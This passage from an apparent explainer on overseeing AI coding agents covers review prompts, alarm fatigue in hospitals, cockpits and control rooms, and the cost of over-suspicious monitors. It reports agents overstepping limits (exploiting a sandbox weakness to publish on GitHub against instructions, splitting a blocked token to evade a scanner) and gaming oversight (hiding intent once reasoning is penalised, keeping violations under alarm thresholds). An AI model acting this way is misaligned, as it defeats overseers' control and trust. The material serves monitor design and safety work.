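The prompt should state the action's effect first because the raw command doesn't show it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user can undo an action and how. Where possible, software should determine these facts, for instance by querying the server, because the agent may be wrong about them. If the prompt includes the agent's reasoning, it should keep it short and label it as the agent's own account. In the same survey, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

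Reviewers need separate options for refusing a command and refusing the whole approach. One developer Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. An option to forbid the outcome would have set an explicit limit that a monitor could enforce.

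Reviewers' authority to stop work matters most when stopping is disruptive. If a reviewer has to justify every pause to a manager whose project is late, she will find reasons to approve. To test whether its reviewers use their authority, an operator can copy Anthropic's method of occasionally replacing the text of a request with a clear violation that cannot run.

### When nobody answers

A review request without a deadline can leave an agent waiting indefinitely. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the system contacts a second reviewer or a manager, or applies a safe default, usually blocking the action. A severe action should never go ahead because a reviewer didn't respond.

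If no reviewer replies, blocking is a good default for an action that hasn't run yet. The branches stay where they are, and the agent can do other work in the meantime. If the suspect agent is already running, refusing one command isn't enough, and silence from the reviewer should lead to a pause, as it would under the safeguard OpenAI was building in October. For minor, reversible actions, such as renaming a file, the operator may prefer to log the event and let the agent continue rather than delay it overnight.

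Stopping an agent is sometimes dangerous. If an agent is halfway through moving a payment system, stopping between two steps may leave the system unusable. The operator should decide before the job starts where the agent can safely halt, for example after the current batch of records or at the last checkpoint.

AWS also advises operators to log who made each decision, when the request arrived and when the reviewer answered. These records can reveal fatigue, since a reviewer who approves 40 database changes in two minutes hasn't examined them.

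### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of this advice into law for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

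Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Annex III rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Cooley reports that the law postponing them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Many coding agents may never fall under Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems.

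The article sets no minimum for how many violations an overseer must catch, so a company could provide a stop button and training on automation bias while its reviewers still approve most dangerous commands. Knowing about the risks may do little by itself to make reviewers careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though knowing about the problems probably doesn't make developers careless.

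### Keeping people on high-stakes actions

In the same announcement that reports the 13.6%, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The recommendation is compatible with that figure because auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study, and a single miss could delete a company's customer records. But human review should be added to auto mode's classifier rather than replace it, since manual approval alone would have let through nearly eight times as many of the dangerous commands.

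A person can also know things that no classifier can find in the transcript. In the independent test of auto mode on ambiguous requests, the classifier allowed most of the violations it checked. The user who wrote "clean up old branches" can clear up that kind of ambiguity in a few seconds by saying which branches she meant. Different reviewers also make different mistakes, whereas the same classifier runs in every session, so an attacker who finds a way past it can use it repeatedly.

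The value of a human review depends heavily on how many violations the reviewer catches. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the production changes that auto mode allows is a violation, and that a review costs 5 units. If the reviewer catches 5% of these violations, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands that auto mode had missed, the review is worthwhile only when H is above 100,000. If the reviewer catches half, it is worthwhile when H is above 10,000. Even if catching half took twice as long per review, the review would be worthwhile when H is above 20,000.

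In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of the developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. But the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. An operator who wants production changes reviewed carefully therefore can't rely on high stakes alone, and has to keep review requests rare, schedule time for them and send them to someone who won't miss a deadline by refusing.

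## What have hospitals, factories and cockpits learned about graded alarms?

Users of coding agents get less careful as approval prompts pile up, and people who work with alarms have long had a similar problem. After many false alarms, they respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The false alarms result largely from deliberate design. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in almost all safety-related workplaces set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

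### How people respond when most alarms are false

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

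Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes real alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are real, someone who responds to 25 of the 100 at random will deal with about six real ones and miss about 19. Under the expected-loss rule, it is better to respond to all 100 if a miss is bad enough, and to none otherwise.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of alarm precision. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the product. They couldn't check whether an alarm was right. By the second half of the experiment, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and to almost all when 70% or more were real. Across all the groups, 35 of the 56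 students responded to at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%, although the averages at low precision looked as if students were matching their response rate to the share of real alarms.

Ignoring the alarms was partly sensible. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring them was better whenever fewer than half were real. It also left more time for the other task. A reviewer whose manager complains about delays but never hears about missed violations has a similar incentive to ignore alarms.

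In the second experiment, 80 other students could check each alarm against the raw data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, the students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98%. When nine in ten were real, they got only 87% right, because they often acted on an alarm without checking it. Because the checks took time, students in the groups where at most half the alarms were real completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The students still checked most alarms when a check took 14 seconds, although the extra workload from another task did affect the result.

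This result is encouraging for operators who send flags to human reviewers. A reviewer who can quickly see whose branches a command would delete may keep checking even if most flags are false. However, checking always revealed the truth in these experiments, while a reviewer may not be able to tell from a transcript what the user had authorised. The experiments also didn't test precision below 10%, and an oversight monitor's precision can be below 1%.

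Evidence from working staff is weaker. *Nurses' Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors* surveyed critical-care nurses in Malawi, whose average score for responding to alarms immediately was 4.46 out of 5. Their scores for ignoring alarms they believed to be false, and for muting alarms when false ones were frequent, were near the middle of the scale. The nurses reported their own behavior, and nobody observed it.

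### False alarms and misses damage trust differently

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means leaving things alone when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that an alarm often means nothing. Missed problems should mainly reduce reliance, as people stop trusting the silence and start watching the process themselves. Dixon and Wickens found support for this in a 2006 study of drone flight.

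*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared the effects of misses and false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while a display warned of aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the basic warning system had ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 cases. In the second, with different pilots, it had four misses and 16 false alarms.

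The pilots with more false alarms took up to about a second longer to respond in some conditions, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But their tracking error was about 11% lower, probably because they could ignore the display while it was silent. They were also much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, which Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain. Each experiment had only 12 pilots, and even in the second experiment about 70% of the warnings were real. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit would remain if a much smaller share of warnings were real.

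Manzey and colleagues, however, cite other experiments in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

People may also rely too much on an AI monitor because they don't discover its misses. A pilot will usually notice a nearby aircraft that the display has missed, but a developer may never learn that an agent copied a password. Staff therefore lose trust in the monitor because of the false alarms they see every day, but not because of the misses they never discover. Their complaints will push the operator to raise the threshold for flagging, even if the misses are doing more harm.

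### Alarms that show how sure they are

A likelihood alarm shows how probable a problem is, for example with a yellow light for a possible fault and a red light for a probable one. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested the idea on people who did a tracking task while deciding whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily demand more attention. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood display improved decisions about the signal when the tracking was difficult, but didn't affect the tracking.

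In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, pilots did no better with a three-level warning than with an on-off one. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found a clearer benefit with 44 students and the simulated chemical plant. Each system raised 68 alerts for 100 containers. With the on-off system, 43% of the alerts were real. The three-stage system divided the same alerts into red ones, of which 88% were real, and yellow ones, of which 29% were. The four-stage system had red (88%), amber (50%) and yellow (18%). (A green light for "no problem" counts as a stage.)

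| System | Alerts the students acted on | Real faults among these | Unnecessary repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Three-stage | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 18 | 10 |
| Four-stage | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

(The last two columns are estimates from the precision of each colour. The students had no other information with which to pick out the real faults.)

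The graded systems clearly reduced unnecessary repairs. The number of misses did not differ significantly between the systems, although misses are usually the more dangerous error. In the three-stage system, about 15 of the 29 real faults among the alerts came with a yellow light, and the students ignored most yellow lights.

With the four-stage system, the students treated yellow almost like green, and amber much more like red. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that an on-off alarm with a higher threshold would work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* Both the four-stage alarm and a high-threshold on-off alarm helped people distinguish real alerts from false ones better than a low-threshold on-off alarm did. People and alarm together missed the fewest faults with the high-threshold on-off alarm, even though that alarm itself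 missed more faults than the others. Because people believed it, they acted on more of the real faults it flagged.

These results are a reason to show reviewers no more alarm levels than they have different responses. In the plant experiments, people chose between repairing a container and leaving it alone, whatever the alarm's colour. Software can still use finer scores to choose between a second check and a block, since repeated warnings don't make it less responsive.

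### NEWS2: checking more often before calling for help

Hospitals in England use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) to detect patients whose condition is getting worse. Staff measure breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. *Utilisation of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* explains that each measurement gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. A patient on extra oxygen gets two more points, and the total, from 0 to 20, determines the response.

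| Score | How often staff check the patient | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient |
| 3 on any one measurement | Every hour | The ward's medical team reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | Every hour | A doctor or another qualified clinician reviews the patient urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

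The separate rule for one very abnormal measurement is useful because a patient with dangerously low oxygen and otherwise normal readings could score 3, the same total as someone with three slightly unusual readings.

At low scores, the main response is to check again sooner. This takes little effort and helps show whether the first reading was temporary. An operator can copy this by having a monitor examine an agent every few minutes after a weak flag instead of every half hour, while the agent keeps working. The intervals themselves don't transfer, because an agent can delete a database in seconds.

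A single score works reasonably well in hospitals because staff fear similar outcomes for every patient, mainly death, cardiac arrest or a move to intensive care. The problems an AI monitor flags vary far more in severity, so a single score would work badly for them.

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is good at identifying patients at risk. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* covers 251,266 admissions to five UK hospitals. NEWS2, a revision of the score, changed how oxygen is scored for patients with a particular kind of respiratory failure. Among the 48,898 patients at risk of this failure, the AUROC for predicting death within 24 hours was 0.860 for NEWS2 and 0.881 for the original score. The revision made the score slightly worse at predicting death in the group it was meant to help, which is a reason to test each change to a monitor's rules.

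It is much less clear that using the score saves lives. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies. The pooled results of 11 suggested that the odds of dying were 21% lower with the score, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 34%. When the reviewers excluded results published only as conference abstracts, the reduction shrank to 9%, and the interval included no effect. Most of the studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, when other things may have changed too. The only randomised trial, with 69,656 patients in Belgium, found no difference in deaths. A study of 13 million UK patients, which compared hospitals that used NEWS with hospitals that used other warning scores, also found no difference. The reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty, although they found no study that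 reported harm.

One possible reason is that staff don't always act on the score. Urgent review is recommended at a score of 5, according to Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*. But *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* found that 93.5% of scores of 5 or more did not lead directly to a medical escalation in a respiratory unit at a large NHS trust with a well-established emergency response system. Some of these scores may have been repeat readings from patients whom doctors were already treating.

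The unit's staff also seem to have noticed things that the score missed. About 15% of the patients they escalated scored below 5. Escalated patients were more likely to die than others even after the researchers adjusted for average scores, so the staff were evidently picking out sicker patients. An AI operator should likewise let people raise a concern when the monitor has not triggered an alert.

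Scott and colleagues found a larger reduction in deaths when hospitals introduced the score as part of a package, which often included rules for calling an emergency team. They did not plan that comparison in advance, and it relies on the same weak studies. Still, the result fits the view that a better warning achieves little unless somebody has the time and authority to respond.

### Collision avoidance: a different action at each level

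Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which uses radio signals from other aircraft to estimate how soon they could come dangerously close. It has two levels of alert.

A traffic advisory comes roughly 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but they should not manoeuvre on this advisory alone. A resolution advisory comes roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and gives a vertical instruction, such as "climb" or "descend". The pilots should begin to follow it within about five seconds. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that their instructions don't conflict.

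Earlier warnings rely on less certain predictions of where the aircraft will go. Pilots can tolerate more false traffic advisories because these require only their attention. A resolution advisory interrupts the flight, but usually only with a small change of height that the pilots can soon reverse. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to alert a reviewer on weak evidence and pause the job automatically on stronger evidence, provided the job can resume where it stopped.

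Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts an air traffic controller. In 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany followed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision-avoidance system was instructing them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed. The two aircraft collided, and 71 people died. An operator of AI agents should also decide in advance what happens when a monitor orders a pause and the job's owner objects, because there may be no time to settle it during an incident.

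### Control rooms: fewer alarms, ranked by consequence

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind events. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The best-known industrial guidance on preventing such overload is now EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of engineering companies, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

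Under ISA-18.2, an alarm has to indicate a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. If the operator doesn't need to do anything, the system can record the event, but it shouldn't raise an alarm. For each alarm, the company writes down the likely cause, the right response, the consequence of doing nothing and the time available to respond. The last two determine the alarm's priority. As a rule of thumb, about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

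The guidance also limits the total number of alarms. An average of about one every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and two is roughly the most she can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. These are planning targets for trained control-room operators, and they don't measure how many accidents a plant avoids by meeting them.

The ranking leaves out confidence. That makes sense when a sensor shows that a tank is overfull, because the reading is usually correct. A monitor's flags are much less certain, so an operator would have to add confidence to the ranking.

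The alarm limit is also too high for flags that need investigation. One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 48 in an eight-hour shift. If each flag took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its responders, one person doing nothing else could examine at most 16. A limit based on measured review times would be better.

*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* shows the problems that can arise when several detectors share a limit on alarms. The researchers simulated warnings for nine symptoms. When each symptom could raise an alarm before 10% of treatments, at least one alarm preceded 35.7% of treatments. They tried two ways to bring the total down to 10%. Giving each symptom an equal share made the alarms more precise but caught fewer cases. With the same 41% risk threshold for every symptom, the system never raised an alarm for nausea or anxiety, because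 they were the least likely to get worse.

A company with separate monitors for file deletions, data leaks and sandbox escapes could make the same mistake. If all three used the same confidence threshold, they might raise many flags for deletions and none for escapes, because escapes are rarer. The threshold should depend on expected harm, so that reviewers still spend part of their time on the most severe kind of violation.

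*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes earlier research on alarms that switch on and off repeatedly. Operators tended to acknowledge these alarms before finding their source, which allowed dangerous conditions to develop. A monitor that repeatedly flags the same harmless retry could train reviewers to acknowledge flags before investigating them, which is another reason to count repeats only once.

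### Patients do not try to stay below the threshold

Unlike a patient's blood pressure, an AI agent can adjust its behaviour to stay below an alarm threshold. It can learn to do this within a session, by observing which actions the monitor blocks, or through training, if interruptions lead to lower rewards. For example, it might split a large transfer into small ones that each get a low score.

This makes the lowest level of a graded alarm more dangerous in AI oversight than in a hospital or a factory. The students who ignored most yellow lights missed real faults, but nobody had deliberately kept those faults at the yellow level. If an agent learned that people rarely examine low-level flags, it could keep its violations at that level. An operator can counter this by sending a random share of low-level flags for full review. If reviewers examine 10% of them and an agent draws 20, the chance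 that they examine at least one is about 88%.

Hospitals also know their base rates far better than operators of AI agents do. In the comparison groups that Scott and colleagues pooled, about 5.3% of patients died, and hospitals record those deaths whether or not the score was high. Researchers can therefore check how many deaths each threshold would have missed. At that base rate, the monitor in the earlier example would have a precision of about 83% instead of 0.9%. An operator of AI agents usually doesn't know its base rate, and a new model can change it overnight. Score bands that work for one model therefore need retesting on the next.

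## What does an over-suspicious monitor cost?

Over-blocking, also called paranoid gatekeeping, means interrupting legitimate work because the monitor is too suspicious. It destroys work when the monitor ends a session by mistake, delays work while an agent waits for a decision, and uses computing power on checks that find nothing. It also causes the cry-wolf effect, in which people take alerts less seriously after repeated false alarms. Users who lose patience may switch the monitor off.

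### The response matters as much as the error rate

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day with 200 checked actions each, and nearly all the actions are legitimate. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the figure Anthropic reported for auto mode, the monitor raises about 8,000 false flags a day. How much time these flags waste depends on what happens after each one. The times in the table are invented.

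| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent retry | 20 seconds of agent time | 44 hours |
| Pause until a person has reviewed the flag | 15 minutes of staff time | 2,000 hours |
| Stop the session | 52 minutes of lost work | 4,800 hours |

(The last row assumes that a session takes two hours and that stopping it wastes everything the agent has done so far. About 5,500 sessions a day would end this way.)

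Reviewing every flag would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour days. Halving the monitor's false-flag rate would save 1,000 of those hours. Replacing review with automatic retries would save all 2,000 and take 44 hours of agent time. To bring review down to 44 hours through accuracy alone, the company would have to make false flags 45 times rarer, or one in about 11,000 legitimate actions. But retries also give a misbehaving agent another chance, so the company shouldn't use them for the most severe flags. If it sends 1% of the false flags to a person and lets the agent retry after the rest, it needs about 20 hours of review a day.

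The 15 minutes don't include the time a flag spends in the queue. If a quarter of the flags arrive at night and wait eight hours, the agents lose another 16,000 hours a day.

A company with too few reviewers will miss real violations as well. Twenty people could examine 640 flags a day. If eight real violations were mixed in with the 8,000 false flags in an unsorted queue, the reviewers would find fewer than one of them on an average day. False alarms are also why OpenAI doesn't page staff around the clock for every workload.

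### Users who switch the monitor off

Many Claude Code users have found ways to avoid approving commands one by one. Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again". Anthropic also found that, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to let some shell commands through. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

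These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, and some of the quarter of sessions that start without checks probably run in containers where the agent can't damage anything important. But they match the experience of at least one customer, Gusto, which adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

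The figures don't show how many users would abandon a monitor with a low false-positive rate. Manual approval interrupts people for routine commands that nothing has flagged, so it is far more annoying than a monitor that is wrong 0.4% of the time. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of auto mode users who later switch it off.

Users can cancel the benefit of a stricter monitor by switching it off in even a small share of sessions. Suppose a company replaces a monitor that catches 90% of violations with one that catches 98%. If users switch the new monitor off in a quarter of sessions, it catches only about 74% of all violations. It is worse than the old one once users switch it off in more than about 8% of sessions. The result is worse still if those sessions are riskier than average. If that quarter of sessions contains half the violations, the new monitor catches 49%.

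### Does less friction mean more work?

Anthropic says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests than other customers on those plans. Customers chose whether to adopt auto mode, so the figure doesn't show that it caused the difference. Developers who already gave agents a lot of work had the most to gain from fewer interruptions. If they were producing five pull requests a week while others produced four, the 25% gap would have existed before anyone switched. Teams may also have adopted auto mode at the same time as a better model.

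Pull requests are also a poor measure of work, because an agent can split one change into three, and someone still has to review each one. To measure auto mode's effect, Anthropic could have given it to a random half of the teams first and compared how much usable work each half completed. But that would only compare auto mode with manual approval. To measure how much work is lost to an over-suspicious monitor, the experiment would have to compare a strict threshold with a looser one.

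### What the checks cost to run

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitors, though the percentage varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitors half of its inference, its total inference bill rises by about 10%. OpenAI told The Register that the cost relates to internal research and that the company won't pass it on to customers. Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code users on several plans for the extra text that auto mode's classifier processes, which removes one reason to switch it off.

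Some of this cost would remain even if the monitor never raised a false alarm, because it still has to screen the traffic. The rest depends on how many cases reach the more expensive stages. Anthropic's published details about its Constitutional Classifiers show how this works. These classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to allow and refuse. They have become much cheaper to run and much less prone to refusing harmless requests. Their error rates don't carry over to agent monitors, because they screen conversations instead of an agent's actions.

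In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. They then wrote more rules describing harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. The new version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Some of the improvement came from the narrower subject, since the same methods produced a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the prototype's original subjects.

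Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 successor refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop in refusals, and adds only about 1% to compute. But the 0.38-point increase in the earlier result represents only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the 2025 work, reports that it was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison between the old design and three newer ones.

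| System | Share of production traffic refused | Compute cost relative to the old design |
|---|---|---|
| Old design (separate classifiers for inputs and outputs) | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system (activation probe, then a classifier) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this comparison, the final system refused about a third less often than the old design, and two of the intermediate systems refused even less. Compute use fell by much more. In red-teaming, the final system had the fewest serious vulnerabilities per attempt, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have reduced refusals by letting more attacks through.

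False alarms in the first stage of a cascade also increase the compute used for monitoring. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second and accounted for about 77% of the total compute. If it had flagged twice as much, the total would have risen by about 23%. In the final system, the probe reuses calculations that the main model has already made, so it adds almost no compute and the second stage accounts for nearly all of the total. Doubling the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates would nearly double that total. It would still be small, but an operator that saves money with a very cheap first stage should track how much that stage escalates.

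### Who gets the false alarms?

A monitor with a low average false-positive rate can still wrongly flag a few people often. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, which makes sense because harmless chemistry questions look most like the ones the classifier should refuse. In a company that uses coding agents, security engineers and system administrators are in the same position.

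Suppose these specialists run 5% of the sessions, and the monitor wrongly flags 4% of their actions but only 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is still about 0.4%. If each session has 200 actions, most users see a false flag in about one session in three, while the specialists see eight per session on average. The specialists have the most reason to switch the monitor off, and their agents probably have access to the most sensitive systems. An operator should therefore measure false-positive rates separately for each kind of work. Where the rate is high, the operator should give the monitor better information, such as which servers the security team may test.

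### Starting strict and then loosening

OpenAI started with a suspicious monitor when it restored access to the long-running model it had taken offline. It calls the first version of the new safeguards "deliberately conservative". It later adjusted them to interrupt users less, and says it aimed to do so without weakening the protection.

Operators can learn from a monitor's mistakes more easily if it starts out strict, because users notice mistaken pauses but may never discover a miss. An operator that starts with a loose monitor may therefore get little evidence that it needs to be stricter. OpenAI could also tolerate more false alarms than usual, because only a limited number of employees had access and they could resume a session after a mistaken pause.

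The complaints can also lead an operator to loosen the monitor too far. OpenAI hasn't published the interruption rate before and after the adjustments or the number of violations the monitor caught, so outsiders can't check whether the protection stayed as strong. An operator can guard against loosening a monitor too far by replaying recorded incidents after each change and rejecting any change that makes the monitor miss a severe one.

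An operator can also measure false alarms before they interrupt anyone. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system for a month in "shadow deployment", where a classifier examines real traffic without affecting the responses.

### When flags affect training

An over-suspicious monitor can do more lasting damage if its flags lower a model's reward during training. The model can then avoid the penalty by behaving better or by revealing less to the monitor.

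Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 point when it does. Cheating on the tests always earns 1 point, but a flag from the monitor deducts 1 point. The monitor always flags the agent if it writes its plan to cheat in its reasoning, but only 20% of the time if it cheats without writing down the plan. Honest work then earns 0.4 points on average, open cheating earns 0 and silent cheating earns 0.8, so training would favour silent cheating.

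OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this effect in models that write out their reasoning before acting. When OpenAI penalised signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models hid their intent. The paper recommends against putting strong pressure on the written reasoning of frontier models.

False flags would probably make this worse, although the OpenAI research did not test them separately. An honest agent might write that it could pass the tests by editing them but won't. If a suspicious monitor flags that remark and the flag lowers the reward, the agent learns to stop mentioning such options. The monitor then has less to read in both honest and dishonest sessions.

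This is why OpenAI keeps flags out of the training reward, as NDTV Profit reported. Running the monitors asynchronously also helps keep them from affecting the reward. If a monitor blocked actions during training, the agent would often fail the task and get less reward, so it could learn which actions trigger the monitor even without a penalty for being flagged.

Because flagged behaviour can still earn a full reward, OpenAI tries to discourage misconduct in other ways. It says it is improving its reward models, which score a model's work during training, to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. The monitors can then serve as a separate check on whether this has worked.

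This separation isn't complete, because OpenAI also uses the flags to help decide whether to modify or pause a training run. If the company keeps modifying a run until the flags disappear, it may select a training method that hides misconduct instead of one that prevents it. This selection pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every sample, because people make only a few such decisions and can investigate why the flags disappeared before continuing.

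### The case for strictness

A very suspicious monitor is easiest to justify when people don't yet understand a model well and can't undo what it might do. OpenAI's long-running model is a good example. OpenAI told it to post its results on a public benchmark only in Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

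The harm here was slight, and the other participants even benefited. But OpenAI couldn't take the information back, and the same would have been true if the model had published passwords or customer records. In another task, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. An operator that estimated the probability of such behaviour from earlier models would have underestimated it and set its thresholds too high.

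A delay usually ends without lasting damage. Suppose a strict monitor delays a project by three months and reduces the probability of an irreversible disaster from 2% to 1%. The delay is worthwhile if the disaster would be worse than 300 months of delay. If the model is so unfamiliar that the probability could be 20%, and the monitor halves it, the disaster only has to be worse than 30 months of delay.

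OpenAI has accepted large delays for reasons like these. It said in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, it wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It acknowledged that its new requirements slow down releases, and it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety standards.

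In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for taking the long-running model offline but argues that monitoring can't be the long-term answer. If a model keeps trying to get around its restrictions, and each new version is better at it, catching the attempts one by one will eventually fail. According to this argument, a strict monitor is useful mainly because it gives developers time to fix the model.

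A strict monitor can also slow the safety research that would make its strictness unnecessary. Safety researchers need to run models too, and OpenAI's pauses in the summer affected some of their experiments. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a slowdown should give a developer enough time to meet a safety standard instead of lasting a fixed period, The Next Web reported. The same principle would help with a strict monitor. Its strictest settings can easily become permanent unless the operator decides in advance what evidence would justify loosening them, such as a month of replayed incidents without a severe miss.

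### Choosing for a particular deployment

Whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on what the extra flags catch and how much time each one takes. Suppose the company with 10,000 daily sessions considers a threshold that would raise its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 1.2%, which would add 16,000 false flags a day and prevent one more violation a day. If the agent just retries after each false flag, the extra flags take 89 hours of agent time a day, so the change is worthwhile if the violation would do more damage than losing those hours. If a person reviews each flag, the violation would have to do more damage than losing 4,000 hours of the reviewers' time.

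For a coding agent that edits a project with good backups, few violations would do more damage than 4,000 hours of work, so the company should keep the looser threshold or use the stricter one only with automatic retries. For a new model with advanced hacking skills, one escape could easily do more damage than that, and users can't easily replace the monitor with something weaker if the developer controls the whole environment. The strict threshold makes sense there even with human review. Many deployments include both low-risk and high-risk actions, and a company can set a strict threshold for access to customer data without applying it to ordinary file edits.

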